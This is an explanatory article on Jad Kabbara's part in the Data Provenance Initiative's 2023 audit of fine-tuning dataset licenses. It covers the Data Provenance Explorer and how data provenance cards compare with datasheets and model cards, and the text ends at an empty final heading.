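# Jad Kabbara's work on the Data Provenance Explorer and data provenance cards

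## Jad Kabbara, the dataset audit and the problem the tools address

The Data Provenance Explorer is an open web tool for finding out where the text used to train language models came from and on what terms developers may use it. A developer can filter training datasets by license, source, language and other properties, then generate a data provenance card, a structured record of the chosen datasets' sources, creators, licenses and composition. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of machine learning and legal researchers, released the Explorer and the cards in October 2023 with an audit of 1,858 text datasets. Jad Kabbara, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was one of the audit's seventeen authors.

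Kabbara works in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. He received his doctorate in 2022 from McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal for work on presupposition, which is what speakers take for granted without stating it. Saying that Roger Federer won a match, for example, presupposes that he played in it. The research won best-paper awards at two of the field's conferences. In November 2022 he joined MIT's Center for Constructive Communication, where he later became a research scientist and led work on using generative AI to understand community conversations at scale. He has since left that post, and the MIT Media Lab's project page, *Data Provenance for AI*, lists him as a former research scientist. The center's profile page, *Jad Kabbara*, is now headed "Research Affiliate (IBM Research)", which suggests that he works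 at IBM, although the biography below still gives his old title.

### Fine-tuning data and how its origins get lost

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns grammar and general facts from a very large amount of unstructured text. In fine-tuning, Mahari and Longpre explain in *Discit ergo est*, developers train it further on curated data to draw out particular abilities and make it more useful. A fine-tuning dataset is a set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Developers often get these datasets in collections, which are many datasets released together. The Flan Collection, for instance, holds 450. Developers find datasets on aggregators, which are sites that host or list them along with their metadata. Hugging Face and GitHub are the best known, and Papers with Code was another until it closed.

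A dataset may carry a license, which grants other people some of the creator's exclusive rights under copyright, subject to conditions. Three kinds of condition matter most to someone training a model. Permitted-use conditions determine whether commercial developers may use the data or only non-commercial or academic ones. Attribution conditions require users to credit the source, and share-alike conditions require them to release any adapted version under the same terms as the original.

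These conditions probably restrict developers more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. American developers commonly defend scraping web text as fair use, an exception to copyright that depends partly on whether the new use serves a different purpose from the original. Newspaper articles and other web text were written for purposes other than training models, whereas fine-tuning datasets are created only for training. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, the preprint that reports the audit, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore expect the defense to be weaker for fine-tuning datasets. Their legal forecast assumes that a dataset's creators hold a copyright in it, which the researchers acknowledge needs checking case by case.

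SQuAD, a well-known reading comprehension dataset, can illustrate how a dataset's terms get lost. Its creators took paragraphs from 536 popular Wikipedia articles and hired crowdworkers to write more than 100,000 questions that the paragraphs answer. Suppose that SQuAD carries a share-alike license, and that a second team rewrites its questions as chatbot prompts and bundles them with a few hundred other datasets. Someone else uploads the bundle to an aggregator, picks a permissive license from the menu and cites only the second team's paper. A developer who downloads the bundle there sees no mention of Wikipedia, SQuAD's creators or the share-alike condition, which the uploader had no power to waive.

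The later steps in that story are invented, but Mahari and colleagues report similar problems. People who repackage data frequently replace share-alike licenses with stricter or looser terms. Compilers of large collections rarely list the original text sources and cite the datasets' papers instead, so the sources are often lost after several rounds of repackaging. Even a careful compiler can be unable to satisfy every license, because datasets in one collection may have contradictory share-alike terms. Mahari and colleagues give the example of the Flan Collection, whose first author, Shayne Longpre, leads the Initiative.

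The confusion can extend to finished models. WizardCoder's developers trained their code-writing model on output from OpenAI's models, then licensed the model for commercial use. This apparently conflicted with OpenAI's terms, which forbid using such output to build competitors.

### The audit and the gap it found

The auditors define data provenance as a dataset's sourcing, creation and licensing history, together with its characteristics. They set out to trace it for 44 collections, which experts in the group had selected for their wide use. They began with fine-tuning data that teaches models to follow instructions and behave well, because developers increasingly relied on it to make models helpful, less harmful and closer to human values. They left out datasets related to common benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

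The main finding concerns missing licenses. The auditors compared what the three aggregators listed for each dataset with what they could establish themselves by a manual search for a license that covered the data and not just the accompanying code. Mahari and colleagues give these counts:

| License category | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 519 | 462 | 351 | 856 |
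| Non-commercial only | 0 | 89 | 161 | 352 |
| Academic only | 0 | 18 | 47 | 80 |
| Unspecified | 1,339 (72%) | 1,289 (69%) | 1,299 (70%) | 570 (31%) |

When an aggregator lists no license for a dataset, users can't tell whether the creator deliberately released it without one or nobody copied the license across. Of the 1,339 datasets with no license on GitHub, the auditors found that 507 allowed commercial use and 374 restricted use to non-commercial or academic purposes. They found no license for the other 458. A company that treated a missing license as permission would have included the 374 restricted datasets, while one that avoided all 1,339 would have needlessly excluded the 507 that allowed commercial use. Licenses that aggregators do list are also unreliable, since the three sites labeled between 16 and 29% of the datasets too permissively.

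These percentages are a poor guide to what developers download, because they count datasets regardless of popularity. Five collections (xP3x, Flan, CommitPackFT and two versions of Tasksource) supply 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets, or 92%. The largest, xP3x, contributes 467 datasets but had fewer than a thousand monthly downloads on Hugging Face, while Dolly 15k contributes seven and had about ten million. The auditors also chose not to remove overlaps between collections, so some datasets are counted more than once. The gap is still clear, because a fall from about 70% to 31% on the same list of datasets is large. But the percentages could be much better or much worse for a developer who uses only a few popular collections.

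The peer-reviewed version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2024), was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2024. It again reports license omissions above 70% on popular hosting sites. *Data Provenance for AI*, from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, gives slightly different figures, with "68%+" for omissions and "over 45" for the number of collections.

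### Who did what

The list of contributions at the end of the preprint names Kabbara as a "core contributor and advisor", the only person with both titles. He led the annotation of text sources and supported the framing, writing and analysis.

To trace where the text in each dataset originally came from, volunteer doctoral students and postdocs read roughly 500 papers describing the datasets. They recorded the original sources, whether a model or a template had generated any of the text, and whether human annotators had worked on it. To catch any sources the readers had missed, the team split each paper into chunks of 4,000 characters and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, list every source mentioned. The volunteers grouped the sources by type and found that about 22% of the datasets drew on online encyclopedias, 16% on social media, and 11% each on the general web and news sites.

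The team did this slow work because, according to the preprint, practitioners told them that they considered more than the license when deciding whether to use a dataset. They also looked at the source of the text, who had made the dataset and whether other developers had already adopted it. But readers could only record what a dataset's creators chose to disclose. For 7% of the datasets, they recorded the source as "undisclosed web".

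Other people built the tools. Longpre, then a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, was the primary designer and coder of the repository and the Explorer's interface. He also led the audit's implementation and the overall manual annotation. Robert Mahari, who was studying for a law degree at Harvard and a doctorate at MIT, led the legal analysis and designed the license annotation process. Nathan Khazam of the engineering consortium ML Commons led the license annotation work. Naana Obeng-Marnu of the Center for Constructive Communication led the visual design, including the Explorer's interactive charts. Anthony Chen ran the automatic labeling of topics and tasks, and Damien Sileo linked the datasets to their entries on the aggregators.

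The list has no separate credit for the data provenance cards. The code that generates them is in the repository, which suggests that Longpre did the programming. But how informative a card is depends on its annotations, and the source entries among them came from the effort Kabbara led. Both tools are most accurately described as collective work. The collective has since grown. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Training Can Undermine the Open Web* reports that it had more than 50 contributors in 15 countries by the time of the collective's 2024 research on website restrictions.

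### What the authors wanted

Web searches found no interview, talk or article in which Kabbara alone discusses data provenance. Longpre and Mahari usually speak for the project, as they did on The Stack Overflow Podcast, but their remarks there are their own. MIT Technology Review named Kabbara one of its Innovators Under 35 for the Middle East and North Africa, but its profile of him covers only his work on small-group dialogue. The papers he coauthored are therefore the best evidence of his aims.

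In the audit preprint, the authors regard the law on training data as unsettled and do not try to settle it. They want developers to have the facts (licenses, creators and sources) and decide for themselves, based on their own reading of the law and tolerance for risk. They also hope dataset creators will choose licenses more carefully, and they state that nothing in the audit is legal advice.

In March 2024 Longpre, Kabbara and five colleagues asked what a common standard for data provenance would need, in an essay for the series *An MIT Exploration of Generative AI*. In the essay, *Data Authenticity, Consent, and Provenance for AI Are All Broken*, they argue that no existing tool for authenticity, consent or documentation can solve the problem alone. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) made the argument most fully in a longer position paper that April, *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance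 for AI are all broken*, which added Katy Gero of Harvard as an eighth author. In June the original seven summarized the essay for policymakers.

The argument starts from how hard it is to undo a bad choice of training data, since methods for making a trained model "unlearn" something often fail to remove it fully or damage the model in other ways. One of the paper's examples is LAION-5B, a dataset of captioned images that was among the most popular of its kind on Hugging Face until reports of thousands of child sexual abuse images led to its removal.

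What exists already, according to Longpre and colleagues in the position paper, is a patchwork:

- Content authenticity techniques, such as watermarks, can establish where an image or a text came from but carry no information about copyright, privacy or bias.
- Opt-out tools such as robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what to leave alone, express a yes or a no and depend on developers choosing to respect it.
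- Documentation standards such as datasheets, which are written questionnaires about how and why a dataset was made, go into much more detail, but dataset creators have taken them up unevenly.
- Libraries of datasets trade off coverage, depth and accuracy. Hugging Face covers a vast amount of data with descriptions that are often incorrect, because its users supply them.

The authors place their own Initiative among the libraries and rate it highly accurate and detailed but limited in scope, because every entry needs expert labor. The limit on scope is credible, but the accuracy rating is a self-assessment, and the position paper gives no measured error rate to support it.

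They list five properties that a unified standard should have, without proposing another standard themselves. It should work for any medium and any source. Users should be able to verify the metadata, or at least judge how reliable it is. The information should be structured, so that software can search it and work out the terms of a combined dataset from the terms of its parts. The standard should allow new kinds of metadata to be added as needs and laws change. Finally, datasets should still be credited after they are repackaged, through structured entries that link back to the originals, much as a bibliography does. They call this symbolic attribution. The 2023 cards were already an attempt at the structured format and symbolic attribution, on a small scale and for text only.

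The authors say companies have an incentive not to adopt such a standard, because disclosing their training data makes a lawsuit more likely. They suggest that lawmakers consider a safe harbor, meaning some legal protection for organizations that tell regulators and the public what they trained on. Companies with good reasons for secrecy, they say, should at least publish aggregate statistics. They also warn that a standard that is too burdensome will favor large companies over small developers and academic researchers, and that one that leaves out important information about bias could give people false confidence in data that does not suit their purpose.

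## How the Data Provenance Explorer works

The Explorer is a website where developers can filter the audited datasets, see which ones match, and view charts of their contents. From the accompanying code repository, they can download the data, filtered by license conditions, and generate a data provenance card for their selection.

In slides for a talk on the project, Mahari and colleagues describe three kinds of user: people training models who need suitable data they may legally use, researchers looking for patterns and biases, and dataset creators who want to see how others use their work. The charts are most useful to the researchers. They show the tasks, text sources and text lengths of the datasets that pass the filters, along with two world maps. One shows how well the datasets cover the languages spoken in each country. In the preprint's version, a country's score is the sum, over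 all languages, of the share of its people who speak a language multiplied by the number of datasets containing that language, regardless of the datasets' size. If 60% of a country's people speak a language found in 100 datasets and the other 40% speak one found in five, the score is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 5 = 62.

The other map shows where the datasets' creators work. The slides put the two maps side by side because a language can look well covered even when few of its speakers made the data. In MIT News' *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*, Mahari gives the example of a Turkish dataset that might contain nothing culturally significant to Turkey because it was created mostly by people in the United States and China.

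The tool covers only fine-tuning text. MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance Explorers* lists it alongside a separate explorer for the preferences websites express about how their data is used.

### What the auditors recorded

Each dataset has an entry with three groups of metadata:

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Name, description and associated paper; the collection it belongs to; links to its pages on aggregators and paper indexes |
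| Characteristics | Languages, tasks, topics, text lengths, format, release date |
| Provenance | Licenses, original text sources, creators' institutions, citation details for the authors, citation and download counts |

A dataset's tasks are what its examples train a model to do, such as translating or answering questions. Its format is how the examples are laid out: a prompt and answer alone, a prompt that includes a few solved examples, an answer with its reasoning written out, a conversation of several turns, or a set of answers ranked from better to worse. The release date is a proxy for the age of the text, which can't be newer than the dataset but may be much older.

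The team filled in the fields using different methods, so some are more reliable than others. Scripts copied license labels from Hugging Face and GitHub, took release dates and citation counts from the paper index Semantic Scholar, and measured text lengths. The team measured length in characters rather than tokens, the units language models split text into, because the same sentence can take many more tokens in one language than in another.

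The team used GPT-4 to label each dataset's topics, giving it 100 randomly chosen examples and asking for up to ten topics the examples discussed. That limit makes the topic counts a weak measure of variety. StackExchange, with more than ten million dialogs, and Joke Explanations, with fewer than a thousand, both have ten topics.

GPT-4 had a smaller role in identifying the original text sources. Kabbara's team used it only to find passages their readers might have missed, and people decided what to enter. This limits the effect of model errors such as a misread paper or an invented source.

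### How the team assigned licenses

License labels needed the most human work. Mahari and colleagues describe a procedure in five steps:

1. Gather every license reported for the dataset on the aggregators, in its paper and in the collection that contains it.
2. Look for a license that the authors gave to the data specifically. A license on a GitHub repository counts only if the repository connects it to the data, and a Hugging Face label counts only if the dataset's creator uploaded it. A link in the paper or on an aggregator counts if it concerns the dataset and comes from its authors.
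3. Name the type, such as MIT, Apache 2 or one of the Creative Commons licenses. Unusual terms become "Custom", and a dataset with no license for its data becomes "Unspecified". If there are several licenses, list them all.
4. Sort the terms by permitted use, attribution and share-alike. Where a dataset has several licenses, the strictest one counts for each condition.
5. Record other facts that a legal team might want to weigh, including the creators, the text sources and how widely other developers use the dataset.

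The second step deals with a common mistake. Programmers often publish a dataset in the same repository as the code that built it, with a license meant for the code. Someone who later uploads the data to Hugging Face then copies that license. Mahari and colleagues think this explains many of the labels that are too permissive.

The strictest-license rule in step four is cautious. If one license on a dataset forbids commercial use and another allows it but requires share-alike terms, the Explorer treats the dataset as both non-commercial and share-alike, although neither license imposes both conditions. This is sensible if the licenses cover different parts of the data, because a developer using all of it must obey both. But if the creator meant to offer a choice between them, the Explorer makes the dataset look more restricted than it is.

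Step five exists because companies differ in how much legal risk they will accept. One legal team may accept a GitHub license that could apply to either the code or the data, while another refuses anything ambiguous. A company may also avoid data made by a competitor, or text from a source that it expects would sue. Developers treat wide adoption as a sign of safety, so the Explorer includes citation and download counts, which date from September 2023. But popularity is weak evidence of safety, because it may show only that many developers took the same risk and nobody has sued them yet.

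### Filtering six collections by hand

Suppose a company wants to build a multilingual commercial chatbot and is considering six well-known collections. Mahari and colleagues give the details needed to filter them by hand. In the names of Creative Commons (CC) licenses, BY means users must credit the source, NC means they may not use the material commercially, and SA means share-alike terms apply. The MIT License is a permissive license written for software.

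| Collection | License | OpenAI output | Languages | Dialogs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Yes | 1 | 52,000 | Out: non-commercial |
| ShareGPT | Unspecified | Yes | 1 | 77,000 | Out: no license |
| Unnatural Instructions | MIT | Yes | 1 | 66,000 | Out: OpenAI output |
| Anthropic HH | MIT | No | 1 | 161,000 | Out: one language |
| Dolly 15k | CC BY-SA 3.0 | No | 1 | 15,000 | Out: one language |
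| OpenAssistant | CC BY 4.0 | No | 20 | 10,000 | Kept |

The company starts with 381,000 dialogs. It first drops datasets with non-commercial or unspecified licenses, which removes Alpaca and ShareGPT. A developer who looked only at the license would keep Unnatural Instructions, which its creators released under the MIT License. But an OpenAI model wrote its text, and OpenAI forbids using such output to build competing models, so the company drops it too. The language filter then leaves only OpenAssistant, with under 3% of the original dialogs.

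A company that needs only English data could keep 186,000 dialogs from three collections. Most of them are in Anthropic HH, which consists of ranked answers that help a model learn which of two answers people prefer. For examples of good answers to imitate, the company would have about 25,000 dialogs from Dolly and OpenAssistant. It would also have to decide how Dolly's share-alike condition applies to a model, because the license was written for works such as text and images and doesn't make this clear.

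Across the audit, filtering strictly for commercial use leaves a company with less data, and that data is older and less varied. Datasets limited to non-commercial or academic use cover an average of 3.4 tasks each, against 1.7 for commercially usable ones. They also include more creative writing, brainstorming and reasoning, and their answers tend to be much longer. Mahari and colleagues suggest that synthetic data may explain much of the difference, since models generated 45% of the restricted datasets and only 13% of the commercial ones. These restrictions were also becoming more common, applying to 61% of the datasets released in 2023, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years.

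### How often Hugging Face's labels are wrong

How much the Explorer improves on Hugging Face's own license filter depends on how often the site's labels mislead people. The published error rates vary a good deal. The preprint's abstract puts them above 50% for popular hosting sites, MIT News reports that about half the datasets had information containing errors, and the slides put missing or incorrect licenses on Hugging Face at 65%. The counts in Mahari and colleagues show what lies behind these figures:

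| On Hugging Face | According to the audit | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Same category as the audit | Same category | 655 |
| No license | Commercial use allowed | 677 |
| No license | Non-commercial or academic only | 217 |
| Commercial use allowed | No license found | 164 |
| A license category | A stricter category | 124 |
| Non-commercial or academic only | A looser category, or no license found | 21 |

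Hugging Face's license labels agree with the audit for 655 of the 1,858 datasets, or 35%. They disagree for the other 65%, which is the figure in the slides. Of the 655 agreements, 395 are datasets for which neither Hugging Face nor the auditors had a license. By far the largest group of disagreements is the 677 datasets that allow commercial use but have no label on Hugging Face. These missing labels keep companies from using good data, but they don't lead anyone to break a license.

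Mahari and colleagues count 505 datasets, or 27%, as labeled too permissively. Only 124 of these have an explicit label looser than the terms the auditors found. Another 217 are restricted but have a blank label, and 164 are labeled for commercial use although the auditors found no license.

Whether the blanks belong in this count is debatable. Mahari and colleagues reason that a dataset without a license imposes no conditions, so developers can often treat it as commercially usable, depending on their country and how much risk they accept. If so, a blank label on a restricted dataset does mislead people. But copyright arises automatically, as the preprint explains, and a creator who grants no license normally keeps all rights. A cautious developer would therefore read a blank as "don't use" and would not be misled by the 217 blanks.

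The 164 commercial labels are unconfirmed but not necessarily wrong. Some are probably code licenses that an uploader misapplied to data. Others may be correct, but someone other than the creator added them, and the auditors' rules excluded such labels.

The claim of more than 50% probably refers only to datasets that have a license label. Hugging Face had one for 569 datasets, and 309 of those labels, or 54%, differ from the audit's. MIT News applied the figure to all 1,858 datasets, which makes explicit errors sound about three times as common as they are, since 309 is only 17% of that total. The clearest and most dangerous errors are the 124 labels looser than the known terms, which make up 22% of the labeled datasets and 7% of the total. That is still far too many for a company to rely on the labels without checking them. But the main problem with Hugging Face's license data at the time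 of the audit was that most datasets had no label.

### What a license filter can't settle

The auditors checked that a license came from a dataset's creators and applied to the data, but not that the creators had the right to grant it. Mahari and colleagues say that the licenses are self-reported, and they include links so that developers can read the terms and consult a lawyer.

Ownership is the most serious difficulty. The creators of SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, can license the questions they commissioned, but the Wikipedia paragraphs belong to other people. Reddit users normally hold the copyright to their posts, while Amazon normally holds the copyright to its product reviews. Mahari and colleagues observe that most dataset developers seem to assume they alone own what they publish. They respond that ownership depends on the source and on how much the creators added. The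 Explorer's source field gives a lawyer a starting point for working out who owns the data, which a license label alone does not.

A permissive license also doesn't show that the people who wrote the underlying text agreed to its use. A dataset's creators can collect forum posts, add labels and release the result for commercial use without asking anyone who posted. The preprint leaves aside whether creators may use copyrighted text this way. A worried developer can filter out a source such as Reddit, but this is imprecise, and the problem is widespread. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that over 80% of the audited content carried undocumented restrictions from its sources.

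A dataset's restrictions can also come from other datasets it depends on. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a text dataset released under the MIT License. Judged alone, UltraFeedback rates as low-risk and commercially usable, but it falls into a higher risk class once the assessment includes the datasets and other material it depends on. The Explorer's strictest-license rule might miss this because it compares the licenses that creators attached to a dataset, not those of everything that went into it.

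OpenAI's terms of use raise a different problem, and they affect about 12% of the audited datasets. The terms are a contract between OpenAI and its customers, not a copyright license, but the auditors count them as a non-commercial license because OpenAI clearly means to prevent competing commercial uses. It is disputed whether the terms bind someone who only downloads a dataset that an OpenAI customer made. That person never agreed to them, and OpenAI may not hold a copyright in its models' output. But anyone who publishes such a dataset can foresee that others will train competing models on it, and OpenAI might have other legal claims, such as unfair competition. Mahari and colleagues address this with a separate filter for OpenAI output.

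The value of filtering by license also depends on whether developers need a license. If American courts decided that fair use covers training on a fine-tuning dataset, a developer could often ignore the dataset's copyright conditions. Mahari and colleagues expect a fair use defense to be weaker for datasets made only to train models. If the defense fails, the license governs what developers may do.

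US courts have not yet given a general answer. In June 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but its library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* describes that decision and another that month, on Meta, as tied to their own facts. In September 2026 the first appeals court to rule on AI training rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defense. Ross had used 2,243 of Westlaw's summaries of legal points to train a competing research tool, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court said this was not a generative AI case. Neither the books nor the summaries were written to train models, so these rulings did not test the preprint's argument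 about fine-tuning datasets.

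## Data provenance cards compared with datasheets and model cards

After choosing datasets, a developer has to credit them and explain to others what went into the model. Most licenses in the audit require attribution, though Mahari and colleagues give the share as both 73% and 85% without explaining the difference. They observe that developers who train on hundreds of datasets commonly cite none of them or cite only the collection. That often does not satisfy a license that requires credit to a specific paper or repository.

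A large collection would be hard to survey even if every dataset in it had a complete datasheet. A datasheet has about 50 questions about a single dataset, so complete datasheets for the 450 datasets in the Flan Collection could contain over 22,000 answers. Anyone who wanted to know how much of the collection came from Reddit, or which parts ruled out commercial use, would have to read through them and keep a tally. Few datasets have such thorough documentation.

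### What a card contains

The Initiative's solution is symbolic attribution, which gives each dataset a structured entry that, like a bibliography entry, identifies it and links to the original and its documentation. A data provenance card is a file of these entries for the datasets a developer has chosen. Its metadata comes from the audit and covers attribution (creators, papers and links), provenance (licenses and text sources) and composition (languages, tasks, text lengths, format and release date).

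Mahari and colleagues use the name "data provenance card" for two forms of this record. One is a readable summary in markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text. It lists the chosen datasets and breaks them down by language, task and license, and developers can paste it into a model's documentation. The other is the structured file, which has a full entry for every dataset and can be searched and processed by software. Most of the advantages that Mahari and colleagues claim for cards depend on this file.

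### A small card for three collections

Suppose a company is building a commercial chatbot in English and has kept the three collections that passed the license and OpenAI filters. A simplified card, made by hand, might look like this:

| Collection | Dialogs | Languages | Text source | License | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 161,000 | 1 | Crowdworkers' conversations with Anthropic's models | MIT | Keep the copyright and license notice |
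| Dolly 15k | 15,000 | 1 | Databricks employees, with some Wikipedia passages | CC BY-SA 3.0 | Give credit; release adaptations under the same terms |
| OpenAssistant | 10,000 | 20 | Volunteers | CC BY 4.0 | Give credit |
| **Mixture** | **186,000** | **20** | **People and models** | **Three licenses** | **Commercial use allowed; attribution and share-alike apply** |

The structured file would be longer because the auditors split Dolly into seven datasets and OpenAssistant into 19. It would have 27 entries, each with its own links and citations.

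The last row applies the strictest-license rule to a mixture, although Mahari and colleagues use it only for a single dataset with several licenses. Extending the rule makes sense for a developer who trains on every part of the mixture. Under the extended rule, Dolly, with 8% of the dialogs, makes the whole mixture share-alike.

Now suppose that the company wants more examples and appends Alpaca:

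| Collection | Dialogs | Languages | Text source | License | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 1 | An OpenAI model | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Give credit; no commercial use; OpenAI's terms also forbid competing models |
| **New mixture** | **238,000** | **20** | **People and models** | **Four licenses** | **Non-commercial only; attribution and share-alike apply** |

One extra row has changed the permitted use of the mixture from commercial to non-commercial. The original 186,000 dialogs, which still make up 78% of the mixture, have the same terms as before. If the company removes Alpaca, it can use the rest commercially again. A single label for the mixture would show that there is a problem, but the company needs the separate entries to find the cause.

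The combined label "non-commercial and share-alike" can also make incompatible licenses look compatible. Dolly's license requires adaptations to carry terms that allow commercial use, while Alpaca's forbids commercial use. If someone rewrote the two as one new dataset, no single license could satisfy both sets of terms, although they could publish the two collections side by side under their own licenses. Anyone planning to republish a mixture therefore needs to check the exact licenses as well as the categories.

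### What the older formats document

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapts a practice from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. Its questions cover seven stages in the life of one dataset: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The dataset's creators state who funded the work, how much they paid crowdworkers, whether the people in the data consented, and which tasks the dataset is unsuitable for.

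Datasheets are partly meant to benefit the people who write them. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting anything, while they can still change their plans, so they oppose automating the process. They also state that datasheets are not for tracking provenance or versions. An automatically generated card would therefore fail as a datasheet, but it records provenance, which Gebru and colleagues deliberately left to other tools.

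The two projects handle legal questions similarly. When Gebru and colleagues tried their questionnaire with product teams, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions in a separate section, so the researchers spread these questions across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones, so that dataset creators would not have to make legal judgments. The Initiative likewise records facts about licenses and sources and leaves the legal conclusions to developers.

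Data statements focus on the people behind a language dataset. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman were concerned about developers using data from one population to build technology for another. They ask dataset creators to describe why they chose the texts, which variety of a language the texts contain, who the speakers and annotators were, and the situation in which the speakers spoke or wrote. A data statement would distinguish the English in Scottish teenagers' text messages from the English in Indian court judgments, while a provenance card might list the language of both as "English".

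The format has since grown to 17 elements in its third version, which *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) sets out. One element covers documentation for source datasets, so a data statement can also describe a dataset's ancestry, provided that someone writes it by hand.

Data Cards are closer to datasheets than to data provenance cards, despite the similar name. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) designed them as structured summaries that a team compiles over a dataset's life. The summaries include information that can't be learned by inspecting the data, such as its intended uses and the reasons for design decisions. Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook* provides a template that opens with a description of at most 200 words.

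Data Cards can describe a dataset's origins in more detail than data provenance cards. Pushkarna and colleagues ask creators how they selected data from each upstream source, whether the new dataset fits the source's original purpose, and what limitations it has compared with the source. A provenance card has only the source's name and the relevant links, which are enough to show that text came from Reddit, for instance, but not which forums the creators chose or why.

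Model cards document trained models rather than datasets. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page record of a model's purpose, performance and limits. They put the most emphasis on breaking results down by group. The developer of a smile detector, for example, would report its errors by age, by gender and by each combination of the two, because a good average can hide poor performance for older women.

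A model card also has a section on training data, where a data provenance card fits most naturally. Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to give full details, but ask them to report at least how the training data is distributed over relevant factors, such as demographic groups. A provenance card could supply the datasets' names, sources and licenses, but not the demographic breakdown, because the auditors did not record it.

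| Format | Object | Who completes it | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | One dataset | Its creators, by hand | Motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution, maintenance |
| Data statement | One language dataset | Its creators, by hand | Reasons for choosing the texts, language varieties, speakers, annotators |
| Data Card | One dataset | The team responsible for it | Sources, intended uses, reasons for decisions, limitations |
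| Model card | One trained model | Its developers | Intended uses, performance by group, limits |
| Data provenance card | Any chosen set of audited datasets | Software, from the audit's entries | Creators, sources, licenses, composition |

### How well the claimed advantages hold up

Mahari and colleagues claim three advantages for data provenance cards over datasheets and data statements: developers can search and filter the cards, the cards link to the original documentation without losing detail, and developers can join cards together.

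Entries in the Data Provenance Explorer use fixed categories, so software can easily find every German dataset with a commercial license. Gebru and colleagues deliberately worded their datasheet questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, which draws out explanations that people can learn from but software can't easily sort. Fixed categories lose the details of unusual cases. Custom licenses make up 9.6% of those in the audit, and a developer has to open the license itself to see what is unusual about it. Users also can't search for information that the auditors never collected, such as how much annotators earned.

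The claim about links is too strong, because a link preserves detail only if somebody wrote the detail down and the page still exists. The audit's list of citations has no paper for some collections, including GPTeacher and Joke Explanations. The auditors also linked datasets to their pages on Papers with Code, which has since closed. Gebru and colleagues address this risk in the datasheet by asking whether a dataset relies on outside resources, whether those will remain available, and whether an archived copy exists. The card's published list of fields has no equivalent.

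Joining cards works well for their entries, but their totals can't simply be added together. The three collections in the example cover one, one and 20 languages, but the mixture has only 20 languages, not 22, because English is in all three. Software can get the right total by merging the lists of languages and counting again, but someone who has only the markdown summaries may not be able to.

Repackaged data is harder to deal with. The audit includes both OpenAssistant and a version of it from another project, OctoPack, each with about 10,000 dialogs in 20 languages. A developer who combined their cards would count about 20,000 dialogs, although many are probably duplicates. Links to a common source can alert a careful reader to the overlap, but measuring it would require comparing the texts.

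### What the cards leave out

The omissions matter most when a license permits a use that the creators advise against. Anthropic HH carries the permissive MIT License, and nothing in the small card above discourages a company from training a chatbot to imitate the dataset's dialogs. Anthropic warns against this in its notes on the dataset, because many of the conversations contain harmful content. The full card's format field would identify the data as ranked answers, which is a hint, but a developer would have to follow a link to find the warning. A good datasheet would include the warning under "uses".

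Cards also lack most of what a reader would need to judge how fairly a dataset's creators treated people. The auditors noted whether human annotators had worked on a dataset, but they did not record the annotators' pay or backgrounds, whether an ethics board reviewed the project, or whether the people who wrote the underlying text knew about the project.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding security questions to datasheets and finds that only a few are needed, since the existing questions already cover some of the subject. Each dataset's creators would answer them for their own dataset. Adding a security field to the provenance cards would take a lot of work, because the Initiative would have to research up to 1,858 answers about other people's data.

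A card also reproduces any mistakes in the audit, and a longer card is more likely to contain one. If 2% of entries were wrong and the errors were independent, a card with *n* entries would be free of errors with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 94% for three entries and 13% for 100. The 2% is illustrative, and real errors probably cluster, since datasets in one collection often share a license. But a card covering hundreds of datasets is still likely to contain some mistakes.

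Under the strictest-license rule, the whole mixture would look safe for commercial use if the auditors missed its one non-commercial license, and a company might give up a mixture it could have used if they recorded one by mistake. The Initiative can correct an entry once for all cards generated afterwards, whereas hundreds of separate documents would each need correcting. But the correction won't change summaries already pasted into a model's documentation.

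Mahari and colleagues say that researchers who train on hundreds of datasets find it onerous to write full documentation by hand. They do not present cards as a replacement for the older formats, but they hope the generated summaries will help with the attribution and composition sections. This is a realistic aim. But elsewhere they say that the card "enables comprehensive documentation", which is true only if the original datasets already have comprehensive documentation to link to.

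In slides for a talk, Mahari and colleagues distinguished their work from datasheets and similar labels by saying they were "actually annotating" the data. This annotation may be their most important contribution. Gebru and colleagues designed a fuller set of questions but relied on each dataset's creators to answer them. The Initiative asked fewer questions but found the answers itself for 1,858 datasets, most of which other people had made.

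### Other machine-readable records

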